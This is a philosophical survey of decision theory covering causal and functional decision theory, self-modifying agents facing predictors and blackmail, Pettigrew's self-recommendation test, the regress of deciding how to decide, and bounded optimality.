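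### Paying to become a one-boxer

Suppose an agent who follows CDT learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, will examine her on Tuesday. On Monday someone offers, for $1, to alter her so that she will take only box B. The alteration would affect what the predictor finds on Tuesday, so CDT takes that effect into account.

- Pay the dollar: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999
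- Keep the dollar, and take both boxes on Wednesday: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

She should pay, and she should still pay if the price is anything below $979,000.

Now suppose she misses the offer and hears it again on Wednesday, after the prediction. Nothing she does can change the probability q that box B is full.

- Pay the dollar: $1,000,000q − $1
- Keep the dollar, and take both boxes: $1,000,000q + $1,000

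The alteration would now cost her $1,001 whatever q is, so she should refuse it. Her theory and her preferences are the same as on Monday, but her acts can no longer affect the prediction.

The change also has to be binding. If she only resolved on Monday to take one box, and still followed CDT on Wednesday, she would drop the resolution and take both, and the predictor would expect this.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar reversal in which an agent can rewrite itself before and after someone copies it, and then plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will score 2 instead of 1. If it couldn't do so before the copying, it doesn't rewrite itself afterwards, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's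 preferences don't fully determine what it is trying to achieve. The agent also needs a way of working out what would follow from each act, and under CDT this changes as the agent loses influence over more of the world.

### Whether the agent has left its algorithm

Suppose the agent is a program, A, and the alteration replaces its code with that of a one-boxing program, B. On Wednesday the machine runs B and gives a different answer than A would have given to the same question, so in that sense the agent no longer follows its original algorithm.

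However, A's code and Monday's offer had already determined that this would happen. We can even describe the machine as running a single, unchanging program throughout, whose only instruction is "carry out whatever code is in memory". A and B are then data for this program.

Both descriptions are accurate. The first describes what the machine is running at a given time, and the second describes its whole history. On either description, A chooses its replacement by A's own standard. On Monday, the CDT agent can install a procedure that will disagree with CDT on Wednesday, but only because CDT favours installing it.

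A reader's comment on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that an FDT agent can copy the decisions of any other theory but can't change which theory it started with, so it has no defence against someone who punishes agents for their original theory. An agent's original code can also matter for less arbitrary reasons, such as when a blackmailer has a copy of it.

### The procedure a CDT agent would install

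A CDT agent can rewrite itself once instead of separately for every predictor it might meet. Soares and Fallenstein work out which procedure it would install at time t if it could choose any. From then on, the new procedure would do whatever CDT, applied at t, would have recommended arranging in advance. This procedure is nicknamed "son of CDT" in online discussions. It takes one box if the predictor examines it after t, and both boxes if the predictor examined it before t.

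Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the cut-off is arbitrary. He imagines a voter who adopts son of CDT at 20, and whose group does better if its members coordinate. He says she would coordinate with friends if their thinking converged with hers in the summer after her birthday, but not if it converged in the summer before.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that she would take either summer into account. Changing herself doesn't cause her friends to vote differently, so CDT gives her no reason to adopt a procedure that responds to their similarity to her. Garfinkel seems right unless her friends can see the change or adopt it from her. Unlike a copy of her made next week, a friend who merely thinks like her won't inherit the new procedure. Son of CDT is therefore both less arbitrary and less cooperative than Bensinger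 suggests.

In a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can predict an agent perfectly from its source code. She has a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand, so a CDT agent that expected someone to steal its code would first rewrite itself to refuse such demands.

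In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides, and she takes this into account by predicting what the original program would do with that opportunity. If the original program would rewrite itself to refuse, she won't release the virus. But the CDT agent treats the program she examines as causally separate from itself, and reasons as follows:

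- If that program rewrites itself, there will be no virus, so it makes no difference whether I rewrite myself.
- If that program doesn't rewrite itself, the virus will come. I will then lose $150 million if I have rewritten myself to refuse, and $100 million if I haven't.

By this reasoning, rewriting itself never helps the agent and may cost it $50 million, so the agent leaves itself alone. The program that the researcher examines also leaves itself alone, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that if the agent were certain that the other program would stay the same, it would pay $49 million to avoid being changed. Son of CDT doesn't help either, because the researcher relies on code from before Son of CDT was installed.

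This is a strong reason not to start an agent with CDT, but a weaker objection to CDT as a standard for the engineer who writes the first version. Her choice of code affects both the agent and any later prediction based on that code, so under CDT she should write a program that refuses. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposes defining FDT in these terms. On this definition, CDT determines which agent to build, and the right act in a problem is whatever that agent would do.

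### Criteria and procedures

Garfinkel distinguishes two things people call "causal decision theory" (CDT). One is a criterion of rationality, the claim that a decision is rational only if it has the best expected effects. The other is a decision procedure that selects acts by that criterion. Someone can accept the criterion and reject the procedure, because building or becoming an agent that follows another procedure may have the best expected effects. Garfinkel is sympathetic to CDT but doesn't think anyone should build AI systems that always act on it.

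MacAskill illustrates the distinction with chess. Checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She needs rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarianism may be the correct standard for actions even if people who consciously apply it do less good than people who keep promises out of habit.

A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standards, people should not use it to make decisions. Garfinkel points out that many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing, partly because the calculations take a lot of effort and partly because others react badly to people who reason that way. Philosophers don't usually think this refutes the theory.

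MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and procedures separately by their expected effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be a cooperative person, for example because others can tell what sort of person you are. He doesn't call this rational irrationality, because the act and the disposition are different things to evaluate.

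Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation. They expect the correct theory to recommend its own use, and don't consider a theory a strong candidate if it recommends that agents abandon it as soon as possible. Demski likewise thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should consist of the best acts. In his view, distinguishing these levels carefully clarifies the conflict in CDT but doesn't remove it.

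A defender of CDT can accept the conflict and explain it by saying that altering oneself on Monday affects the prediction, while taking one box on Wednesday doesn't. But she is already assuming that only effects matter. Her opponents think it is a mistake to evaluate Wednesday's act separately from the disposition that produces it.

### Judging a theory by its followers' success

Several philosophers have argued for a closer connection between rationality and success. David Gauthier held in 1986 that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Edward McClennen wanted rationality to be a capacity that helps people and not a liability. Christopher Meacham's more cautious principle is that if we expect people who use one theory to be generally richer than people who use another, that is some reason to favour the first.

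Preston Greene calls theories of this kind "success-first". He says a decision theorist invents procedures as an engineer would and tests them as a scientist would, much as a pharmaceutical researcher tests whether a medicine works. Bensinger places FDT in this tradition. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from loved ones, who might adopt it and do worse.

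Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, accepts that being irrational can sometimes be beneficial. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since you can no longer avoid the demand. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

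He also argues that it is unclear whether followers of FDT do better. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, most one-boxers see a million dollars and most two-boxers see an empty second box. But if we compare people who see the same thing, two-boxers get $1,000 more. They get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the second box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. One-boxers do better only if we take into account how likely each kind of person is to find the second box full.

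Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of decisions should take this into account. Even then, which theory does better depends on the environment, because someone might offer good options to followers of CDT and bad ones to followers of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave. Defenders of CDT can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this standard, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

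*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) describes a choice between a transparent box and an opaque one that can pose a problem for any decision theory. If the theory recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it recommends the opaque box, they get nothing. So it seems right for them to take the transparent box, but someone who follows another theory may be right to take the opaque one. Either the rational choice depends on which theory a person follows, or the two people face different problems. This makes it hard to rank theories by how well their followers do in "the same" problem.

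In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A son who followed CDT would also exist, and would avoid the misery by having no children. A commenter objects that the father must have reasoned about his own father, and so on back through the generations, which makes the story inconsistent. Schwarz replies that he means a version in which the connection between father and son is only probable, so nothing in the story is impossible.

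He suggests that an engineer could get many of the same benefits by changing what an agent wants. An agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, even if it follows CDT. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones each serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10 years. A clone who cares equally about both sentences compares the totals:

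| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is never worse for her and is sometimes better. This answers the claim that agents need FDT to cooperate or resist threats, but only by giving them different goals. An agent that wants to remain selfish can't use this solution. Schwarz's agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which doesn't worry him because he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

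Schwarz also objects that when an FDT agent supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem, it isn't clear whether FDT's outputs in other problems stay the same. If they can change too, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's main counterexample excludes future encounters and almost all uncertainty. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the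 bomb in Left.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too and there would be no bomb.

The calculation behind this advice compares policies. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death.

- Take Left even after reading such a note: expected loss D/10²⁴, because there is a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake.
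- Take Right after reading such a note: expected loss almost exactly $100.

The first policy is better if D is below $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who thinks burning to death is worse than losing any amount of money can therefore reject Left without rejecting FDT. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, because people judge tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes badly. But MacAskill would still say that you shouldn't knowingly pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

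MacAskill bases this on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows what state the world is in and what payoff each act will give her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. He considers this one of the most basic requirements on any decision theory.

Demski replies that the story includes the predictor's failure rate, so we should evaluate a policy by the odds that applied before anyone read the note. Those odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. Demski compares the person who complains about the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet at excellent odds and now calls it irrational.

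The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost, while the person with the note can still take Right. A gambler who could cancel a losing bet would do so. Demski can answer that a habit of cancelling would change the odds here, since the predictor would have foreseen it. This supports being someone who takes Left, but the two sides disagree about whether it also supports taking Left after reading the note.

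Bensinger answers that a CDT agent would rather not be bound by Guaranteed Payoffs. If the agent could alter herself before the prediction, she would make herself someone who takes Left, as long as death was less bad for her than losing $10²⁶. So by CDT's own standard, following the principle as a general policy makes things worse. Bensinger sees little reason to adopt Son of CDT, which abandons the principle anyway, instead of updateless decision theory.

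Garfinkel thinks this shows only that CDT is self-effacing. He considers it a more serious flaw for a theory to recommend an act that is certain to make things worse, though he admits he has only intuition to support this. Another participant in their exchange draws a comparison with voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of a certain set of reasonable requirements, and suggests that perhaps no criterion of rationality can both recommend itself and avoid making things worse. Garfinkel agrees that there may be no correct criterion.

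Several commenters also point out that Guaranteed Payoffs has an unwelcome result in a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so under the principle she should not pay. A driver who can foresee this will leave her in the desert. MacAskill can say it is best to be someone who pays, but he has to add that paying is still the wrong act.

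Another commenter notes that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, then anyone who does see one knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, then someone who sees a bomb might be the simulation. A selfish person would still take Right, because it saves her life if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she will soon stop existing whatever she chooses. An updateless agent can't reason this way, because she evaluates whole histories of the world without marking one of the copies as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying updateless decision theory to people, who have such selfish goals, but not for designing machines that lack them.

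*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an online essay from August 2025, compares MacAskill's objection to a mistake about a coin toss. Someone can take a box that wins her $10,000 if a fair coin landed heads and loses her $100 if it landed tails, for an average gain of $4,950. It makes no sense to ask her whether she should take the box if the coin landed tails, because she can't know how it landed. But the person facing the bomb has read the note, so she does know which case she is in. The comparison works only if she may be the simulation, but MacAskill stipulates that she is certain what her acts will bring about.

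A July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, keeps FDT's practical advice but gives a different reason for it, something like cooperation with one's past self. This makes taking Left easier to understand, since people sometimes keep promises even when doing so hurts them badly. But MacAskill's agent never promised anything, so she would have to honour a commitment that she would have made if given the chance.

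*How to not do decision theory backwards* questions whether intuitions about cases should carry any independent weight. On this view, the intuition that you should take Right is only a claim that there are decisive reasons to take Right, so the case for taking Right must rest on those reasons. MacAskill can accept this, because he can give the reason that taking Left will kill you. His opponents' reason for taking Left is that people disposed to take Left almost never face a bomb. The two sides disagree about whether that fact is still a reason for someone who has read the note.

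### Applying a theory to the choice of theories

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) proposes a test that doesn't depend on such intuitions. A decision theory is supposed to identify good means to an agent's ends, and using a particular theory is one such means, so we can apply the theory to the choice among decision theories. A theory is self-recommending if it permits choosing itself and self-undermining if it doesn't.

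Pettigrew arrives at this test by criticising an older kind of argument, such as the following one against maximin, the rule that selects the option with the best worst case. Suppose an agent must choose between 1 unit of utility for certain and 3 units only if it rains tomorrow, and then between another certain unit and 3 units only if it doesn't rain. Under maximin, she takes the certain unit each time, for a total of 2. If she had gambled both times, she would have had 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew objects that this shows only that maximin performs badly in one kind of situation, and it might make up for that elsewhere. Weighing the situations against each other requires a decision theory, and he uses the one under examination so as not to assume that it is wrong.

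To apply the test, he supposes that an agent knows she will face a choice between two options but doesn't know which two. She assigns probabilities to the choices she might face and to the states of the world that determine the payoffs, and she allows for how she would break a tie. The value of each theory for her then depends on what she would get by using it in each of these situations.

Expected utility theory passes this test. Its value for a theory T comes to:

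value of T = the average, over the choices she might face, of the expected utility of the option that T selects

In every possible choice, expected utility theory selects an option with the highest expected utility. No other theory can do better in any single choice, so none can have a higher average expected utility, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the choices.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory often fails to recommend its own use. It lets cautious agents give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. One version squares that chance, so a 50% chance of 3 units, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, and the agent prefers 1 unit for certain. But if she has only a 50% chance of facing that choice, and will otherwise get 3 units whatever she does, she prefers in advance to gamble. Planning to gamble gives her a 75% chance of 3 units, worth 0.75²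 × 3 ≈ 1.69, while planning to take the certain unit is worth 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. If she still follows the theory when she faces the choice, she will take the certain unit, so in advance she would prefer to follow a different procedure.

- If she uses her own theory, she gets at least 1 unit, with a 50% chance of 2 more: 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5.
- If she uses expected utility theory, she takes the gamble when it arises, so she has a 75% chance of 3 units: 0.75² × 3 = 1.69.

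By her own standard, she would do better with expected utility theory. Pettigrew's calculations cover a much wider range of possible choices. In one, an agent who squares probabilities prefers to raise them to a power between 1.2 and 2, which is less cautious than squaring but more cautious than expected utility theory.

In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew also finds that most rules for agents with imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. These agents represent their uncertainty by a range, such as "between 20% and 40%". The only rule that avoids this problem requires them to act as if their probability were the midpoint of the range. *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), in *Theory and Decision*, reports a milder result. Popular rules for imprecise probabilities never undermine themselves in a straightforward way, but they often require an agent to adopt a strategy that matches expected utility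 theory. They also often forbid choosing at random among the options they allow.

Pettigrew argues that a self-undermining theory, one that implies that using it is irrational, can't be correct. If all its verdicts about rationality were right, using it would be irrational. But it couldn't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all right. He sets aside theories that are too hard to compute.

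The argument is persuasive if using a theory only means choosing the options it permits, but less so if other people respond to which theory an agent uses. Pettigrew's proof assumes that the states of the world don't depend on the agent's options, and he leaves causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory for future work. In the case of the $1 offer, CDT doesn't recommend itself on Monday, when it assigns a value of $990,000 to being a one-boxer and $11,000 to remaining a follower of CDT, but it does recommend itself on Wednesday. A defender can say that CDT is right about acts on both days and that only the effects of following it have changed.

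Defenders of Buchak's theory can't use this defence, because the theory fails even when nobody predicts the agent or responds to the theory she follows. They could say that the best plan for many possible choices need not contain the best decision in each of them. They would then have to accept that a cautious agent may have good reason to bind herself before she learns which choice she faces, even if nobody else will ever know.

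Passing Pettigrew's test does little to show that a decision theory is right. Maximin passes because every theory has the same worst case, in which both options give the minimum utility. A theory that permits everything also passes, since it permits its own use. The proof that expected utility theory passes also works for a theory that minimises expected utility. An agent following that theory picks the worst option in every choice, so the theory has the lowest average utility of all, and the agent ranks it first. A program with this aim could apply the test without error and find no reason to change.

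## Deciding how to decide without an endless regress

An agent that uses a decision theory to choose between decision theories must also decide how long to spend on the choice, which theories to compare and what to do if the calculation is too hard. If a decision is rational only when the agent made it by a procedure it had rationally chosen, then the agent must have chosen that procedure by another rationally chosen procedure, and so on, so no decision could be rational unless the agent had first made infinitely many others.

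### From Ryle to the economists

Gilbert Ryle used this regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. He pointed out that people can also plan stupidly, so on this view intelligent planning would itself require earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the view is absurd.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, argues that a theory can lead to an infinite regress without being absurd. Game theorists often assume that the players all know the rules, all know that they all know them, and so on without end. Nobody objects, because there is an equivalent definition that doesn't mention infinity. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, every further level recommends the same decision, and vicious otherwise. Cath (2013), in *Regarding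 a Regress*, argues that no regress argument like Ryle's, including more recent versions, has succeeded.

Economists came to the problem by considering the cost of thinking. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The obvious remedy is to count thinking as an expense and do only as much as is worthwhile, but working out how much is worthwhile takes more thinking, which has its own cost.

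### A calculation that leaves out its own cost

Suppose an agent has to choose an investment. If it picks one immediately, it can expect to make $100. Comparing the investments first would add $16. Working out a good way to compare them would add another $8, and each further level of deliberation would add half as much as the one before. Every level takes time worth $3.

| Levels of deliberation | Gain from the last level | Total cost | Net result |
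|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $100 |
| 1 | $16 | $3 | $113 |
| 2 | $8 | $6 | $118 |
| 3 | $4 | $9 | $119 |
| 4 | $2 | $12 | $118 |
| 5 | $1 | $15 | $116 |

Anyone with this table can see that the agent should stop after three levels. Infinitely many levels would add only $32 in total, while the cost would grow without limit.

But the agent doesn't have the table. If it spends another $3 working the table out and then stops after three levels, it ends up with $116, whereas a habit of always stopping after two would have made it $118. So it shouldn't work out the table, but it could only learn this through another calculation, which would also cost money. Because the gains shrink, there is a best place to stop, but finding it may cost the agent more than it gains.

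Mongin shows how this can go on forever, using a simple version of a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm chooses how much to produce at each wage rate, and it pays programmers that wage to calculate the answer. Let e be the wage, r a rule that assigns an output to each wage, U the firm's profit before it pays the programmers, and C the cost of programming the rule.

- At level 1, the firm looks for the rule that maximises U(e, r(e)).
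- At level 2, it takes the programmers' pay into account and maximises U(e, r(e)) − C(e, r).

The level 2 calculation costs money too, and only level 3 takes that into account. No level includes its own cost.

Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more to program if it contains more distinct decisions. Suppose the best output is 10 tonnes when the wage is low and 6 tonnes when it is high. The level 1 rule, "10 if low, 6 if high", contains two decisions. At level 2 the firm can do better with "if the wage is low, adopt the rule 'always 10'; if it is high, adopt 'always 6'", because each adopted rule contains only one decision and is cheaper. But the level 2 rule itself contains two decisions, so level 3 replaces it in the same way, and level 4 replaces that one. The replacements stop only if the best output is the same at every wage. As *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* notes, a procedure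 that gives the same answer in every situation is usually irrational, because it ignores the evidence.

This regress is vicious by Mongin's definition, though it may do the firm little harm. If "always 10" and "always 6" cost the same to program, the firm produces 10 tonnes at the low wage and 6 at the high wage at every level, and only the rule keeps changing. If the costs differ, the output could change too. Mongin accepts that his conclusion depends on his assumptions, including that the wage affects the cost at every level. He presents it as an argument against optimisation rather than an impossibility theorem.

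Mongin's standard for judging such cases is useful apart from the model. He calls an application of a decision principle reflectively coherent if the principle gives the same answer when the agent also applies it to that application. Optimisation fails this test in the firm's case. It can't be defended by saying that every principle fails, because Mongin gives one that passes: "optimise up to some level, then keep whatever that level recommended". This rule passes because it never reopens the question. He admits that it may be grossly inefficient, so reflective coherence doesn't show that a procedure is good.

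### Lipman's hierarchy of procedures

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about optimisation. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or choose an alternative that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows the number and the rule, so in principle it has all the information it needs. But it hasn't worked out whether the number is prime, so both answers seem possible to it, although one is logically impossible and computing would rule it out.

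Lipman builds up the agent's options in stages.

1. The first set, D₀, contains the actions themselves. The agent has some initial impression of how good each one is.
2. D₁ adds every procedure for learning more about those actions. A procedure specifies a first computation and then, for each possible result, either an action or another computation. Acting at once also counts as a procedure, so D₁ includes everything in D₀.
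3. The agent may be unsure about the new options. It may not know how long a test for primes takes, or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. D₂ adds procedures for finding that out, such as looking up a better algorithm.
4. The agent may be unsure about those procedures as well, so there is a D₃, a D₄ and so on.

Even together, these sets don't contain every option. For example, a procedure could start with a computation about the uncertainty at the first stage, continue with one about the second stage, then one about the third, and so on forever. The agent could follow this procedure, but it isn't in any of the numbered sets, because each set has a highest stage and the procedure goes past it. Banning procedures that run forever doesn't remove the problem. If a single computation can have infinitely many results, a procedure can respond to each result with a computation from a different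 stage. That procedure finishes after two steps, but there is no highest stage among the computations it might run.

Lipman therefore continues past the finite stages, numbering the later ones with the transfinite ordinals. The first of these, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. At stage ω he collects everything from the finite stages, at stage ω + 1 he adds the procedures that this collection makes possible, and he goes on in the same way.

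The process eventually stops producing anything new. A procedure that draws on only finitely many stages is already in one of the numbered sets, because any finite list of whole numbers has a largest member. Procedures that draw on infinitely many stages can fall outside those sets. But Lipman proves that there is a limit to how many stages any procedure can draw on, and that some sequences are so long that, for any procedure within this limit, some stage comes after all the ones it draws on. Every possible procedure has therefore already appeared at some stage of such a sequence. The set of options is then a fixed point, meaning that applying the construction again leaves it unchanged.

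At the fixed point, the model includes all of the agent's uncertainty about its options, and every way of reducing that uncertainty is one of the options, so there is no higher level at which the agent could choose how to choose. Lipman then assumes that the agent takes the option that seems best to it. The procedure it uses is "optimal" only in this sense. That procedure might be "test a few small divisors, then guess", and it might be a poor choice, because the agent's impression of its options can be badly wrong.

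The result assumes rather little about how the agent reasons, but a lot about its impressions. The agent must have some view of every option in the final set before it does any computation, and adding options to the model mustn't change the agent's view of the earlier ones. Lipman also limits how many stages a single computation can provide information about. Without this limit, there would always be more procedures than the model could represent, and no fixed point. The proof shows that a suitable set of options exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it or an account of how the agent's impressions arise from the facts.

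*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that a transfinite hierarchy has little to do with the problems that agents with limited time and memory face. Lipman can reply that the economist uses the hierarchy to describe the agent, while the agent itself simply acts on its impressions. This answers the charge that the agent would need infinite time. But the agent avoids the regress because Lipman builds it to act on its impressions, so it never decides whether to do so. He has shown that a limited agent can consistently be described as optimising, but not that it has any reason to trust the impressions it acts on.

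Some uncertainty remains even at the fixed point. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. A similar limit applies to a program that computes its output by first running a complete copy of itself.

### When it is rational to stop

People don't work through such hierarchies either, but stop at some point and act. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the regress problem to be explaining what makes stopping rational. On Lin's account, an agent may stop once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts.

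An agent can meet the condition without proving that stopping is best. The investor in the table can't tell whether a fourth level would gain $2 or $4, so continuing isn't obviously better, and the investor may act. It doesn't have to verify the condition either, because that would require a procedure for deciding what is obvious, and the regress would start again. The condition has to be true of the agent's situation, whether or not the agent thinks about it.

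The difficulty is in the word "obviously". An agent that is bad at noticing the benefits of further thought will stop early, and by this standard it will have stopped rationally. That seems right for judging whether to blame the agent, but less so for judging whether it has a good way of making decisions.

Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that an agent should at some level settle for a satisfactory result and stop deliberating. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* replies that settling also requires decisions. The agent has to set a standard for "satisfactory", choose an order in which to look at the options, and decide whether to lower the standard if no option meets it. People often deliberate about all of these.

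The same paper proposes judging acts, methods of deliberation and choices of method separately. Its main example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Trusting a quick method may still have been sensible, since most quick judgements are right and checking every one would take far too long. So a good choice of method can lead to bad reasoning and a wrong answer.

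If the levels are separate, the converse should hold too. An act can be rational because it is the best one available, whether or not the agent picked the method that led to it. The regress then never starts, because it depends on the premise that each decision gets its rationality from the one above. An unwelcome consequence is that an agent who happens on the best act by a foolish method has still acted rationally, so we can criticise only the method.

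### Uncertainty about which theory is right

A regress also arises when thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to maximise expected value or to be more cautious. It needs a second-order theory of how to act under that uncertainty, but it may be unsure about the second-order theories as well.

In some cases the levels settle on an answer. Take a bet that pays $12 or nothing with equal probability, and an agent that is split evenly between two theories:

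- The neutral theory values the bet at its average payoff.
- The cautious theory values it halfway between the average payoff and the worst one.

The bet is worth $6 under the neutral theory and $3 under the cautious theory. The agent doesn't know which theory is right, so in effect it faces an even chance of $6 or $3. It can apply both theories to that uncertainty, and then to the uncertainty that results.

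| Level | Neutral theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $4.50 | $3.75 |
| 3 | $4.125 | $3.9375 |
| 4 | $4.03125 | $3.984375 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns approach $4. If the alternative to the bet is a certain $3.50, the agent can stop at the second level, where the bet is already worth more than that under both theories. If the alternative is a certain $4, no finite level settles the comparison, because the bet is always worth more than $4 under the neutral theory and less than $4 under the cautious one. But the agent can avoid going through infinitely many levels by proving that the cautious value plus a third of the gap is $4 at every level, so the bet is worth exactly $4.

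A general theorem guarantees that the levels settle in this way under the following conditions:

- The agent gives positive probability to only finitely many theories, and all of them measure value on a common scale.
- Each theory assigns a value to every act, whatever the agent's uncertainty.
- A small change in the values that a theory takes as inputs makes only a small change in its verdict.
- The agent treats uncertainty about theories in the same way as uncertainty about facts, so the same theories apply at every level with the same probabilities.
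- When the values at some level differ, the agent's final value for the act lies strictly between the highest and the lowest of them.

The last condition makes the range shrink at every level, and the others ensure that the shrinking range converges to a single number. A second version of the theorem drops the third and fourth conditions, but its levels have to continue through the transfinite ordinals, as Lipman's do.

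The last condition excludes some familiar theories. Under maximin, an option is worth only its worst outcome, never a compromise between outcomes. Suppose an agent gives maximin a probability of 1% at every level and otherwise maximises expected value. It considers a bet that pays $10,000 with a probability of 99% and otherwise nothing. The expected value is $9,900 at the first level and $9,801 at the second, and it falls by another 1% at each level after that. A little over 900 levels up, it is below $1. The agent should then prefer a guaranteed dollar to the bet, although it was 99% confident in a theory under which the bet is worth almost $10,000. If the agent also gives some probability to the opposite theory, under which every bet is worth its best outcome, the range of values never shrinks.

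The theorem also assumes that the probability of each state of the world is the same whichever act the agent chooses. It therefore doesn't cover uncertainty between causal and evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where the two theories differ over this assumption. An agent might also be unsure about the theorem's conditions. The theorem shows that an agent can be uncertain about theories at every level and still reach a definite answer, but the agent can't be uncertain about everything.

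### The best program for a machine

In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that avoids the hierarchy of levels. They called it bounded optimality. A machine M can run only certain programs, because its speed and memory are limited. Let L be the set of those programs, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in environment E. Then:

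best program = the l in L that maximises V(l, M, E)

For example, a machine sorts parcels that arrive once a second for an hour, and it earns $1 for each parcel it sorts correctly. It can use one of three programs. The quick one takes 1 second per parcel and is right 90% of the time. The second adds a half-second check to the quick one and is right 99% of the time. The thorough one takes 3 seconds per parcel and is always right. The machine misses any parcels it has no time for.

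| Program | Earnings on this machine | Earnings on a machine ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | $3,240 | $3,240 |
| Quick with a check | $2,376 | $3,564 |
| Thorough | $1,200 | $3,600 |

The quick program is bounded-optimal on the slower machine, even though it gets one parcel in ten wrong, and the thorough program is bounded-optimal on the faster machine. Both programs are fixed algorithms, and bounded optimality depends on how their results compare when the machine runs them.

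Bounded optimality avoids Mongin's difficulty. The firm's calculations always left out their own cost, but V already reflects the parcels a program misses by deliberating for too long. L also includes programs that deliberate about how to deliberate, to any depth the machine can manage, so there is no separate level at which to choose among them. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best.

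But someone outside the machine does this maximising, not the program, as when a programmer compares all the programs in L before building an agent. If the parcel sorter searched L for the best program, it would miss parcels while it searched. The program running that search would itself be in L, most likely with a low V. Even a small memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, far too many to test one by one, so the best program on a machine will usually never check whether it is the best.

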